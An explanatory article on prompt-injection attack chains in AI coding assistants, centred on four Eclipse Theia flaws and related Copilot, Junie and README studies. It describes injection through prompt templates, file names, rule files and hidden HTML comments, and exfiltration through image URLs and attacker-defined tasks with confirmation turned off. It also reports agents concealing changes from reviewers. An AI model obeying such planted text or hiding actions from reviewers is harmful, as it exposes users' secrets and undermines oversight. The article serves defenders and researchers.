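# How AI Chat Features and Untrusted Workspaces Combine into Attack Chains

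## What a workspace is and how an AI assistant uses it

An AI coding assistant is a language model connected to a code editor, the program developers use to write, run and test software. The developer types a request into a chat panel, and the editor sends it to the model along with material from the project. The editor then makes any file changes or runs any commands specified in the model's reply, and displays the answer. Microsoft's Visual Studio Code (VS Code) with GitHub Copilot works this way, as do Cursor and the open-source Theia IDE.

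Developers often download strangers' code to study, repair or build on, and an assistant helps most with code that its user does not yet know. But the person who wrote the project also wrote much of the text that the editor sends to the model. A hostile author can use this to start an attack chain, a sequence of features that each work as designed but together cause harm, such as giving an attacker a copy of the user's private files.

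### What the folder holds

A workspace is the project folder open in an editor, including its settings and other configuration files. According to VS Code's *Core editor features*, it lets the editor restore open files and layout, apply project-specific settings, and store task and debug configurations. Most projects come as a repository, a folder with a history recorded by a program such as Git. Cloning a repository means copying it, including its configuration files.

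VS Code keeps a project's settings in a subfolder named .vscode. Many are trivial, such as tab width, but others hold the path of a program for the editor to run, such as a linter, which checks code for mistakes. VS Code's *Workspace Trust* documentation lists these settings as a danger because the path could point to malicious code. The same subfolder holds task definitions, which name commands the editor can run, such as a build step. Teams share these so that everyone builds and tests the project in the same way, but anyone who clones a repository can run a stranger's task without knowing what it does.

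AI assistants have added more files of this sort. The most common is the instruction file, in which a team writes down where new code belongs or which tests to run. VS Code supports file names including AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md and copilot-instructions.md, depending on the assistant. GitHub's *Copilot customization cheat sheet* marks such instructions as automatic, whereas the user has to pick a prompt file by hand. In Theia IDE, if the workspace is a single folder, the main coding agents send the full text of its AGENTS.md with every request.

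Theia also uses prompt templates, which are files of reusable instructions that the editor inserts into the text it sends to the model. In a folder the user has marked as trusted, the project's templates override the editor's defaults, so a repository can replace the standing instructions of a built-in agent.

A workspace can also list MCP servers. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for connecting models to outside software, and an MCP server is a program that offers tools to a model, such as web search or access to a team's bug reports. Some servers run remotely, while others run on the user's computer, where the editor starts them with a command from the configuration. VS Code's security guide therefore groups MCP server commands with tasks and hooks (commands that run at set points in an agent's work) as executable configuration, and advises users to check all of it before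 they trust a project.

### One chat request, step by step

Suppose a developer has just cloned an unfamiliar project and asks an AI assistant how the project checks passwords. The assistant's language model cannot open the project to find out. *The Coding Harness Behind GitHub Copilot in VS Code* (Kasper, 2026) explains that language models only produce text and that a layer of ordinary software, which Kasper calls the harness, does the rest. Together, the model and harness make an agent, which is a language model that can act through tools, in a loop, on a user's behalf.

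The harness begins by assembling a prompt, the complete text that goes to the model. VS Code's *Understand context in AI agents* lists seven ingredients:

- system instructions, often called the system prompt, which are the editor's built-in guidelines for the agent
- customizations, such as the project's instruction file
- the user's message
- the conversation so far
- implicit context, such as the file currently open
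- files and other sources that the user has attached
- the results of earlier tool calls

The developer typed one of these, and the editor's maker wrote another. The workspace's author can have supplied text in any of the other five, though in the conversation history only indirectly, when an earlier answer or tool result contained project text. The supplied text can include file names. For example, Theia's general-purpose and coding agents receive the paths of the files open in the editor, with a note that these may or may not be relevant.

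The model's reply is either an answer or a tool call, a request for the surrounding software to do something, such as read a file or run a command. For the password question, the first reply will probably be a request to search the code. The harness checks that the request has the right form, runs the search, adds the result to the prompt and sends everything to the model again. The next replies might be requests to read particular files. Kasper distinguishes a turn, which is one message from the user and the eventual response, from a round, which is one pass through this loop. A turn can take many rounds, so text from a file that was not in the first prompt can enter the prompt in the fifth round, while the developer is still waiting for an answer.

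Some tools need the user's approval before they run. Theia requires approval each time by default, but the user can allow individual tools to run without it. MCP servers add their tools to the same loop.

When a reply contains no tool call, the loop can stop. The editor then converts the reply's markup into links, images, diagrams and formatted code, and displays the result. Theia, for example, draws a diagram wherever a reply contains a block of diagram code. If an image is on a remote server, the editor has to contact that server to show it.

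### Why the model cannot separate instructions from data

Because of how language models work, the model does not reliably act on the developer's question and use the rest of the prompt only as information. If it did, all this would be fairly safe.

Older software had a similar-looking problem called SQL injection. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases, and for years attackers could type fragments of it into a web form and have the database run them. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's data to the database separately, so that it never interprets the data as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argues that prompt injection has no equivalent fix. A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word,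 from the tokens so far, and it receives both commands and documents as tokens. He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix the problem.

His example is a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. An applicant hides a sentence in a CV that tells the model to approve the application, and the model complies. This is indirect prompt injection, in which a model follows text placed in material it reads as if the text were an instruction from its user. The attack works without any access to the recruiter's system.

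Developers label each part of the prompt as system text, user text or tool output, and they train models to give these different weight. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes labels and delimiters as useful engineering but not a hard security boundary.

An experiment in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) helps explain why. The researchers trained simple classifiers to predict, from a model's internal activity, which label surrounded a piece of text. The training texts were identical apart from the label, so the classifiers could learn only the label. The researchers then took messages that real users had written and labelled them as tool output. The classifiers still gave "user" a probability of 76% to 88% across the four models tested, which suggests that a passage's wording affected how the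 models represented it more than its label did.

The same measure predicted whether an attack would succeed. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a private file, the success rate rose from 2% when the injected request scored lowest as user text to 70% when it scored highest. The four models tested had 20 to 120 billion parameters, and the researchers leave larger models to future work.

Leading commercial models resist most indirect prompt injection attempts. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and about 3% succeeded. Some attempts succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both of which now have successors. These are rates per attempt by people competing to break the models, so they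 do not measure any one developer's risk of harm. But even a low rate may be enough for an attacker who publishes a repository and can wait for many visitors.

### The threat model

An untrusted workspace is one written by people the user has no reason to trust, such as an unfamiliar repository. A threat model states what an attacker can and cannot do. Here the attacker writes the repository, and the user opens it and sends an ordinary chat request. The attack does not require the user to run the project's code. The attacker has no account on the user's computer, no control over the editor or the model, and no way to type into the chat.

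Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested nearly this situation in *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell*. They put hostile instructions into a file of coding rules, gave the assistant a normal programming task, and recorded which commands it executed. Across 314 test cases on 2025 versions of Cursor and GitHub Copilot, the attacks succeeded between 41% and 84% of the time. These rates are far above the competition's, though the two are hard to compare because the models and tasks differed. One likely reason for the gap is that an assistant loads coding rules in order to follow them, so it obeys a hostile instruction there more readily than one buried in a document.

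The attack chains described below end in one of two harmful outcomes, exfiltration or code execution. Exfiltration means sending private data to someone who should not have it. Ordinary traffic between the editor and the model does not count, even though it often carries source code to a company's servers, because the user has chosen that recipient. Code execution means that a command chosen by the attacker runs on the user's computer, normally with all of the user's permissions. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* describes both outcomes, saying that a poisoned conversation can expose access tokens and confidential files, or run arbitrary code without the user's explicit consent. GitLab's *Security considerations for editor extensions and CLI tools* lists passwords and source code among the data an agent can reach when it is not isolated from the rest of the computer.

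Hostile repositories are older than AI assistants and do not depend on them. *VS Code Team Member Blames User Trust Decisions in Repo-Based Attacks* (Visual Studio Magazine, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the security firm Jamf described attackers who published malicious projects that misuse VS Code's task files. Editors address this danger with workspace trust, which keeps risky features off until the user vouches for the folder's authors.

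When researchers find a flaw in a product, it usually receives an identifier from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue that gives each known flaw a year and a number so that everyone can refer to the same one. For example, CVE-2025-36730 is a flaw in the Windsurf editor that let instructions in a file's name reach the model, according to Liu and colleagues. Many entries also carry a score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), in which 7 and above is high and 9 and above is critical. The score reflects how easily an attacker can reach the flaw and how much damage follows, and it is lower if the victim has to do something first, such as open a folder. The basic score measures only severity, so a flaw can rate 9 even if no one has ever exploited it.

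## A worked case: four attack chains in Eclipse Theia

In June 2026 the Eclipse Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, published records of security flaws in Eclipse Theia. Piotr Ryciak, a security researcher, had found four attack chains that let a hostile repository use the editor's AI chat to leak a user's data or run commands on their computer. The chains affected versions before 1.71.0, which came out in May 2026. Ryciak's report and a separate record for each main feature are public, so readers can fairly easily tell what each feature contributed to the attacks.

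### What Theia is and who builds on it

The name Theia covers three related things, according to an overview by the Eclipse Foundation (2026). The Theia Platform is an open-source framework for building code editors and other engineering tools. Theia AI, part of the platform, helps tool makers connect language models, manage prompts and coordinate agents. The Theia IDE (integrated development environment) is a finished editor that anyone can download. It shares some components with VS Code and can use VS Code extensions, but it is not a modified copy of it.

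Many people use Theia without knowing it, because companies release products based on it under their own names. Version 2 of Arduino's editor for its hobby electronics boards is built on Theia and has millions of users, according to the Eclipse Foundation. Texas Instruments and STMicroelectronics use Theia for their chip-programming tools, and Samsung uses it for a program that analyses graphics performance on Android. The Eclipse Foundation's *The active ecosystem of Eclipse Theia adopters* says that many other tools run on Theia without public acknowledgement.

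Ryciak's chains probably did not affect all of these products, since a company can use the platform without Theia AI. AMD, CrossBreeze and Lonti are among the companies that have built Theia AI into their tools. GitLab's *CVE-2026-44688* (2026), an entry in a database of flawed software packages, places one of the flaws in the @theia/ai-ide package, so a product without that package was probably safe from it. The official CVE records list only Eclipse Theia itself, so they don't show which other products contained the vulnerable code.

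According to the Theia IDE documentation, the AI features are off until the user enables them and connects a language model. The attack chains could work only against users who had done both.

### Two ways in and two ways out

Ryciak tests AI systems for weaknesses at the security firm Mindgard. He reported the Theia flaws to the Eclipse Foundation in *Identified Vulnerabilities in Eclipse Theia AI Features*, which sorts them by their place in an attack. Mindgard's *Vibe Check* (2026) describes a talk in which he presented similar problems in several other coding tools.

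What he calls "prompt injection primitives" are entry points, the places where an attacker's text reaches the model. He found two: prompt templates that Theia loaded automatically, and file or directory names containing instructions. His "impact vulnerabilities" are features through which a misled model could do harm. There were two of these as well, remote images in the chat and task definitions. Each entry point could lead to each outcome:

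| Entry point | Data leaves through an image | A command runs through a task |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt template | A template changes the agent's instructions, and the agent's answer includes an image address containing private data | A template changes the agent's instructions, and the agent starts a task that the attacker defined |
| File or directory name | The agent follows instructions in a name, and its answer includes an image address containing private data | The agent follows instructions in a name and starts a task that the attacker defined |

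The two chains in the right-hand column had an extra requirement, a workspace setting that turned off tool confirmation.

### Prompt templates

Theia's developers made prompts editable partly on principle. EclipseSource, a consulting firm that works on Theia, asked in *System Prompt of the AI-Powered Theia IDE Leaked!?* (2025) why so many AI tools hide the prompts that determine how they behave, and presented Theia's openness as an advantage. Editable prompts also let a team adapt an agent to its own project and keep the template in the repository, so everyone who clones the project gets the same agent.

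Before version 1.71.0, Theia loaded a workspace's templates even if the user had not trusted the folder. According to *CVE-2026-46580* in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, these files could override or extend an agent's system prompt. This made templates an unusually strong entry point, because the editor itself presented the attacker's text as an instruction.

But a template is only text. On its own, it could make an agent unhelpful or misleading, which could harm users who relied on its answers, but it could not contact the attacker's server or start a program. The agent needed another editor feature to do either.

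### File and directory names

File and folder names reach the model because an agent needs them to navigate a project. Theia Coder, the main coding agent, can list all the files and folders in a workspace and then open those it needs. Architect, an agent for planning and analysis, can do the same.

CIRCL's *CVE-2026-44688* (2026), the Luxembourg computer incident response centre's copy of the official record, describes the flaw as a failure to distinguish these names from system instructions. Better labels would probably have helped, but the experiments on role confusion described earlier suggest they would not have been enough. Theia also could not stop sending the names, as it could with an optional template, because the agents depend on them.

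An instruction in a name also worked only if the agent encountered it during its work. Ryciak describes names as influencing an agent while it analyses a repository, whereas a template could be in place before the agent read anything. That may be why he notes that the user's message could be arbitrary only in some cases, without specifying which. Like a template, a name could do nothing except influence the model.

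### Images in the chat

Theia's chat displays answers written in Markdown, a simple markup language, so an answer can include images. The Markdown for an image contains the image's web address.

Before version 1.71.0, Theia fetched images from any external URL, according to the CVE Program's *CVE-2026-22551* (2026). A model influenced by an attacker could write an image URL that included private information from the workspace or the conversation. When Theia requested the image, it sent that information to the attacker's server.

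This feature would have been far less useful to an attacker without an entry point, because the attacker could not write the model's answers, and a model answering an ordinary question would not normally put a password in an image's address. Once the attacker could influence the answer, though, the image could load without the user's permission. Tool confirmation did not apply because displaying an answer is not a tool call.

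### Task definitions and the confirmation setting

An agent that changes code should also check that the code still works, and it can use the project's task definitions to do so. EclipseSource's *Eclipse Theia 1.69 Release* (2026) says that Theia Coder prefers workspace tasks and specialised file tools, and falls back on its own shell commands. This seems the more careful choice in an honest project, where the team has already decided which commands are suitable, but in a hostile project the attacker chooses the commands that the tasks run.

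The CVE Program's *CVE-2026-44691* (2026) states that versions before 1.69.0 could run these tasks without requiring workspace trust. Of the features in the four chains, task definitions came closest to being dangerous without AI. The record describes a malicious repository that causes commands to run after a user clones and opens it, and mentions the AI chat as a way to trigger this automatically. Someone or something still has to start a task, and in Ryciak's chains the agent did so.

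Theia's default approval step should have stopped the agent, since the user could have refused an unexpected request to run a task. The command chains bypassed this step through the workspace's own settings file, which could turn confirmation off.

There are good reasons to let users skip some confirmations. Version 1.69 let users of Claude Code, an Anthropic agent that can run inside Theia, approve a tool for a whole chat session because approving every call had become tedious during long runs. The user makes that choice, whereas in the command chains the attacker's folder determined whether Theia would ask the user about the attacker's commands. Eclipse Theia's *Workspace Trust in the Theia IDE* now describes tool confirmation as one of the guardrails that an untrusted workspace cannot lower.

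The setting could not run anything by itself. It removed the confirmation prompt that Theia would otherwise have shown when an agent tried to use a tool. A command chain therefore needed the attacker's folder to supply text that influenced the agent, a task for the agent to start, and the setting. A data chain needed only the text, because the editor could already fetch images.

### What the user had to do

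According to Ryciak, the user had to clone the malicious repository, open it in Theia and send a message in the AI chat, but not mark the folder as trusted or approve a tool call.

Ryciak reports that injection through templates worked on macOS but only intermittently on Windows, where it depended on the message and the template. He does not mention Linux, name the language models involved or give success rates. His report is good evidence that the chains could work, but it gives little basis for estimating how often they would have worked against an ordinary user, which probably depended a good deal on the model.

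### Four CVEs and their scores

The task flaw received its own CVE, so there are four in all:

| Feature | CVE | Severity score | Affected versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt templates | CVE-2026-46580 | 8.4 (high) | Before 1.71.0 |
| File and directory names | CVE-2026-44688 | 8.4 (high) | Before 1.71.0 |
| Images in the chat | CVE-2026-22551 | 6.7 (medium) | Before 1.71.0 |
| Task definitions | CVE-2026-44691 | 8.4 (high) | Before 1.69.0 |

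None of the four covers the confirmation setting by itself. It appears in the task record as a condition for the automatic attack.

The Eclipse Foundation set these scores for its own project, using CVSS 4.0. Ryciak had proposed treating all the flaws as high severity. The Foundation rated all four attacks as simple to carry out, with no need for an account on the computer, but requiring the user to actively participate. The image flaw scores lower because it threatens only the confidentiality of data. For the other three, the Foundation assumed that an attacker could also alter data or disable the system.

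That assumption is a little odd for templates and names, which cannot alter anything by themselves. They have the same score as the task flaw, presumably because the Foundation rated each entry point by the worst chain it could start. This seems sensible, since a score for the text alone would be nearly meaningless. But the three scores of 8.4 therefore partly reflect the same harm and don't represent three separate ways to run a command.

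### Report, fixes and publication

Ryciak probably reported the flaws before 10 March 2026, when EclipseSource announced version 1.69. That release stopped Theia from running workspace tasks in untrusted folders, which broke both command chains as he had described them. The announcement does not mention this fix. The data chains continued to work for two more months. The records for templates and names still list command execution as a possible outcome for every version before 1.71.0, including 1.69.

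EclipseSource's *Eclipse Theia 1.70 Release* (2026), dated 16 April, announced that the AI coding features had left beta and that the chat panel would be open by default in new workspaces. New users of Theia Coder would start in Agent Mode, in which the agent can write directly to files, after a one-time confirmation. The same release extended workspace trust to some extensions, including the built-in Git extension, according to the Eclipse Foundation's *Arbitrary code execution via untrusted git repository configuration*. The AI chat still worked in untrusted folders.

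Version 1.71 closed the remaining chains in such folders by turning off all AI features until the user grants trust. EclipseSource's *Eclipse Theia 1.71 Release* (2026) announced the version on 21 May and presented the change as an improvement, without mentioning the flaws. The Foundation reserved CVE numbers for the flaws involving names, images and tasks the next day, and published all four records on 18 June. By then the fix for templates, names and images had been available for four weeks, and the fix for tasks for a hundred days. Projects often hold back details in this way so that users can update before attackers learn of a flaw, but users who read only the release announcements had no particular reason to update quickly.

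Companies that build on Theia may have updated later still. The project makes a quarterly release for those that want a stable base. EclipseSource's *The Eclipse Theia Community Release 2026-05* (2026), published on 19 June, describes the new trust rule as closing "an important gap".

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) adds its own assessment to many CVE records. It recorded exploitation as "none" for the flaws involving names, images and tasks. The NVD entry for the templates flaw gives no exploitation status. CISA's assessments date from 18 June, the day the flaws became public, so they would not reflect any attack that came to light later.

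CISA also marked the three flaws as not automatable, which is compatible with Ryciak's description of the attacks as fully automated. Ryciak meant that a chain needed little from the user and could finish by itself once the user had sent a message. CISA's category concerns whether an attacker could automate the whole attack against many targets, and here each victim first had to download and open the attacker's repository.

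## How text in a workspace becomes an instruction to the model

In Theia, an attacker could put instructions in a prompt template, which became part of the system prompt, or in a file name, which the model received only as information. Other editors also send the model text from many places in a project, presenting some as instructions and some as reference material. How the text is presented affects how likely the model is to obey an attacker's text, and sometimes which safety checks still apply.

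### Levels of authority

Companies train language models to rank the text in a prompt by its source. The system prompt ranks highest because the product's maker normally writes it, and the user's messages come next. Material that arrives through a tool should have no authority, so the model can use facts from a web page but should ignore any instructions in it. But the model cannot independently check who wrote a passage. If an editor places a stranger's file among the user's instructions, the model is likely to treat the file as if it came from the user.

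| How the editor presents the text | Typical sources | What the model should do with it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Prompt templates | Follow it, usually even if the user objects |
| User-level instruction | Rule and guideline files | Follow it as if the user had typed it |
| Background context | File names, READMEs, code comments | Use it as information about the project |
| Tool result | Issues (bug reports and requests), web pages | Use it as information from an unknown source |

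These categories overlap. An agent usually uses a tool call to open a README, the file that explains what a project does and how to install it, so the README is technically a tool result too. But a project's owners control its README, while an issue or a web page can come from anyone, even when the user has good reason to trust the project.

Authority matters partly because model makers defend against prompt injection by training models to treat instructions as suspect when they appear where they don't belong. Rule files are meant to contain instructions, and a team that uses one to require tests before every change wants the agent to comply without objecting. To resist a hostile rule file, the model would have to judge each instruction by its content, and many harmful instructions look much like routine tasks.

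Giving untrusted text a low rank only partly protects the model. The role-confusion experiments suggest that text in a web page can gain some of a user's authority if it is written like a user's message. If the editor already presents an attacker's file as instructions, the attacker doesn't need to imitate a user.

### Rule and guideline files

Galster and colleagues found that 90.6% of repositories configured for coding agents include rule files, according to *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026), a study of how developers review these files. Developers also download rules written by strangers. One public collection had more than 33,000 stars (GitHub's bookmarks) when Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used it for their experiments in *Your AI, My Shell*.

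According to Mindgard's *From Project Guidance to Command Execution*, JetBrains' AI coding agent, Junie, read a guidelines file from the project and treated its contents as additional user-level instructions whenever the developer used the chat. In November 2025, Mindgard's Aaron Portnoy found that a hostile guidelines file could make Junie run a command in the background, bypassing both the read-only restriction and the approval step that should have stopped it. In his demonstration, Junie sent out the contents of the project's .env file, where developers often keep passwords and access keys. JetBrains fixed the flaw (CVE-2026-41153) four weeks after the report.

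Junie gave a file from the repository the user's authority, and its approval check did not cover every way of running a command. With a working check, the developer would at least have seen a request to approve something odd. Mindgard does not explain how JetBrains fixed the problem, so it is unclear whether Junie still treats guidelines as coming from the user. It may well do so, since teams write guidelines to be followed.

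Liu and colleagues describe a related problem in Cursor 1.7 and earlier. The editor automatically loaded a project's rule files, which, combined with permissive settings, could let an attacker run commands (CVE-2025-61592).

The benefit of these files is less certain than their popularity suggests. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* also cites tests by Gloaguen and colleagues, in which project-level context files did not significantly improve agents' success at programming tasks and raised the cost of running the model by over 20%. A team may still have good reasons to write down its conventions, including some that a benchmark would not measure. But if the gain is small, there is less reason for editors to give the files so much authority in a folder from a stranger.

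### File names and READMEs

In 2025 the security company Tenable showed that file names could direct GitHub Copilot's chat in VS Code. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* describes how the editor added a list of the folder's files to the user's prompt, so a file name worded as an instruction reached the model along with whatever the developer typed, even a greeting.

Tenable tested version 0.28.0 of Copilot Chat with the model Claude Sonnet 4 and rated the flaw as medium. The attack did not always succeed, which Tenable attributed to randomness in the model's output or to other protections. Some actions also needed the user's approval, though Tenable notes that people may quickly approve a series of requests without fully understanding them.

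The advisory notes that the editor "escaped" the names. Escaping marks special characters so that a program will not mistake them for commands. This works well for a program that looks for particular characters, but it left the words in the names intact for the language model to read.

Microsoft, which handled the report, decided in October 2025 that this was not a security vulnerability. It considered the behaviour part of the intended design of workspace trust, and said that feature should mitigate the problem. Tenable expected no fix. The disagreement is about who is responsible for a folder's contents once the user has trusted it. Microsoft's position is consistent, but it places a heavy burden on users, few of whom would think to inspect a project's file names before trusting it.

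A README is a more natural place for instructions, because much of it already tells the reader what to do. *You Told Me to Do It* (Kao, Li et al., 2026) took 500 real READMEs from GitHub, split evenly among five programming languages, and added to each an instruction that would leak a private file. The researchers then asked an agent to install the software. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, already an old model when the paper came out, and could use the terminal, the file system and the internet. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the private data reached an outside server. Under the conditions most favorable to the attacker, this happened in up to 85% of trials.

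The position of the planted text within the README made little difference. Blunt commands worked better than polite suggestions, which the agent tended to skip as optional. This fits the idea that a model is more likely to treat text as an instruction when it is worded like one. The agent was also much more cautious about emailing a private file than about sending it in other ways, apparently because its training had covered some routes better than others.

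Kao and colleagues could not run the same test on Cursor or GitHub Copilot, but they tested four models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in a simulation. Each model tried to use a data-leaking function in 46% to 79% of 150 runs. No data could leave the simulation, so these rates measure how often the models obeyed and would overstate the harm in an editor that blocked the transfer.

### Issues and web pages

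When a developer asks an agent to fix a reported bug, the agent has to read the report. On GitHub, anyone with an account can file one as an issue. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) contrasts issues, which outsiders write and the maintainers' agents read, with the README, which the maintainers write and visitors' agents read. Maintainers can therefore face an attack even in a project they wrote themselves.

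Nakibly and Babo searched about 143 million issues, pull requests (proposed changes to a project) and comments for text that GitHub hides from readers but agents still receive. Attacks were rare. Two thirds of the hidden text aimed at AI came from projects coordinating their own agents. For instance, an agent might leave a hidden note saying it had claimed a task so that other agents wouldn't work on it.

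These notes make it less clear which sources take priority. A model should not follow instructions in a comment thread, but the projects have deliberately set up their agents to act on notes there. Anyone who can comment can imitate a note. Nakibly and Babo found 47 hidden markers across ten projects that recorded an approval or a bypassed check, the sort of message an attacker might want to forge.

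Some projects turn outsiders' text into instructions more directly. The owner of a small game bot had a coding agent build features that players requested, and the bot filed each request as a GitHub issue. One issue contained hidden instructions for the agent to add a large secret reward for the player and conceal it from reviewers. The agent's job was to treat players' requests as specifications, so a general rule against obeying issues would not have helped.

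### What automatic loading removes

Before AI assistants, a hostile instruction in a README worked only if a person followed it. Developers read the installation steps and entered the commands themselves. Many no doubt pasted them in without much thought, but they had a chance to notice something wrong and stop.

When a developer opens a new project and asks how it checks passwords, the editor can automatically send the project's rule file to the model with the question. The developer may not know the file exists, and so may not review it before it is sent. GitHub Copilot requires users to pick a prompt file by hand, which at least gives them a reason to look at it first.

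A chance to read the file would help only if people recognised the attack, and Kao and colleagues also tested whether they did. They recruited 15 people aged 23 to 30 from a European university, with backgrounds in computer science, electrical engineering, information systems and robotics. All had used READMEs. Each person reviewed three of the altered files, and nobody recognised an attack in any of the 45 reviews. In about 24 reviews the reader did not comment on the planted text, and in about 18 the reader criticised only its grammar or style. In the other three, the reader expressed a vague unease without identifying the instruction.

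The instructions to the readers partly explain this. The researchers asked them to find sentences that needed clarification, revision or removal, and deliberately did not mention security. The task resembles ordinary reading, so the result is weak evidence of how a careful security review would go. The sample is also small. Even if 18% of such readers could spot the planted text, there is about a one in twenty chance that nobody in a group of 15 would. The study supports the claim that most casual readers would miss a well-disguised instruction, but it doesn't show that people can't find one when they look for it.

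A page's source can contain text that people reading the displayed page can't see. GitHub never displays HTML comments, which are notes that authors can leave in the source, but an agent that receives the source gets the comments too. Nakibly and Babo found hidden text in the READMEs of 5.1% of the two million most-starred repositories, and almost all of it was innocent, such as notes to human editors, so its presence alone isn't suspicious. Projects also put hidden guidance into the forms they provide for new issues and pull requests, and GitHub copies it into every submission, so someone can post text aimed at an AI agent without having written it.

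Software also has trouble recognising attacks. In the GitHub study, an AI classifier labelled 1,019 of the items that went to manual review as attacks, and the reviewers confirmed 32 of them. Many false alarms are likely when real attacks are so rare, but some arose because the same sentence can be harmless or hostile depending on who wrote it and whose agent it addresses. For example, a project may tell its own agent to skip a check, but an outsider who writes the same instruction is attacking the project.

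### How often models obey

The success rates of 41% to 84% quoted earlier for Cursor and GitHub Copilot come from AIShellJack, an automated test that Liu and colleagues built in 2025. They took test cases from a public library that security teams use to check their monitoring, and removed openly hostile language from the descriptions. The resulting 314 malicious instructions cover 70 techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods. They planted the instructions in coding rule files and tested them on five real projects.

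The assistants used Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Cursor's automatic choice of model. The researchers let them run commands without asking for approval, a setting that Liu and colleagues defend as common practice and that made a large automated test possible. The rates therefore show how often the assistants obeyed when nobody was checking. A developer who read each approval request could have stopped some of the attacks. The study is now best read as a record of how assistants behaved in 2025 when hostile text reached them with considerable authority and few obstacles.

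Newer models resist prompt injection much better, at least in their makers' tests. With each major model, AI companies publish a system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks that now often covers prompt injection. VentureBeat reported from one card that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. Digital Applied (2026), an agency, gives rates from the Claude Fable 5 card for coding attacks that adapt to the model's responses. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* covers OpenAI's tests of instructions hidden in emails, web pages, code repositories and other material. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives results from a general test by the security firm Gray Swan.

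| Model | Test | Attack success rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Coding, 200 attempts | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 2.09% | Digital Applied |
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | Coding, adaptive attacks | 0.41% | Digital Applied |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | Gray Swan's general test, within 15 attempts | 2.0% | The Decoder |
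| GPT-5.6 Sol (August 2026) | Indirect attacks on agents | 3.77% | TechRepublic |

All of these models have since had successors. The rows are not a ranking, because the tests differ. For example, Opus 4.8 has a higher rate than the older Opus 4.6, but a harder test seems a more likely reason than a weaker model. Anthropic described Fable 5's underlying model as broadly comparable to its predecessors in resisting attacks on agents, with a coding score between those of Opus 4.8 and another earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview.

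A model's resistance to attack also depends heavily on the setting. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in the coding test, but when it operated a computer through the screen without extra safeguards, single attempts succeeded 17.8% of the time, and VentureBeat reports that the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. An assistant that both edits code and browses the web may therefore be less resistant than the coding test suggests.

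These tests also differ from attacks that begin in a rule file. OpenAI's indirect tests put the hostile instruction in tool output, where the model should not follow instructions. A low attack success rate in those tests is weak evidence that a model would resist a hostile instruction in a rule file, which the editor presents as the user's own guidance. Some of the apparent improvement since AIShellJack may reflect this difference in authority, though better models surely account for a good part of it.

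Outside tests, including the public competition described earlier, mostly show that capable models resist most attempts. Nakibly and Babo replayed 43 attacks they had found in GitHub issues and pull requests against five models. One small, fast model carried out 19% of them, which suggests that the choice of model matters, since companies often use small, cheap models for routine work such as sorting issues. When the researchers first removed HTML comments from the text, no attack succeeded. This was much more dependable than training, but it would not stop instructions in visible text.

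### What a low rate means

The 0.41% success rate, like the competition's figures, is a rate per attack attempt. Most repositories contain no attack, so the rate is not a developer's chance of losing data. For someone who opens a few well-known projects a month, the risk from any one chat request is probably tiny.

Even a low success rate per request can give an attacker several successes across many users. If 1,000 people opened a hostile repository and each sent one request, a rate of 0.41% would mean about four successes, and a rate of 3.77% would mean about 38. Each further request could give the attack another chance.

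An average can also hide large differences between attacks. A model that resists 99.6% of attempts may resist most texts almost every time but fail fairly often against a few. An attacker needs only one text that works, and setups with the same editor and model are likely to have similar weaknesses. The attack success rate for a particular repository could therefore be well above the published average or practically zero.

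The Decoder notes that OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Lower attack success rates still help, because they make attacks less profitable and protect most people most of the time. But security engineers normally look for a defence that works every time, as parameterised queries do against SQL injection, and they would urgently fix a database that ran an attacker's commands on 0.41% of attempts.

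## How tool calls and workspace settings lead to running code

Even when a model follows an attacker's instructions, no command runs until the harness carries out a tool call. The harness first checks the call against its approval rules, which determine whether it runs the call, asks the user or refuses. Because these rules are ordinary software, they can stop an attack that has already manipulated the model. But in some editors, an attacker could change the stored rules.

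### How the harness checks a tool call

The harness sends the model a description of every available tool along with each prompt. The model chooses a tool and fills in the details, such as a file name or a command. GitHub explains that a VS Code tool can include a step that prepares a confirmation message, which the user sees before the tool runs. When GitHub examined the editor in 2025, the tool that installs extensions always needed confirmation, but the tool that reads files did not, because confirming every read would be tedious.

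Claude Code has three kinds of permission rule. A deny rule blocks a tool call, an ask rule makes the program prompt the user, and an allow rule lets the call run without a prompt. The program checks them in that order and applies the first match, so a narrow allow rule can't make an exception to a broad deny rule. Anthropic stresses that the program, not the model, enforces these rules, so a hostile instruction file can change which tool calls the model attempts but not which ones Claude Code permits.

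Terminal commands are the hardest calls to check, because a single tool can run any of them. VS Code splits a command line into its parts and skips the approval prompt only if the user's rules allow every part. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* calls this check "a best-effort convenience, not a security boundary", because it can misread the syntax of some terminals and miss disguised commands. Claude Code's rules have a similar limit, because they match the text of a command and the same program can often be run with different text.

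### Where the rules are stored

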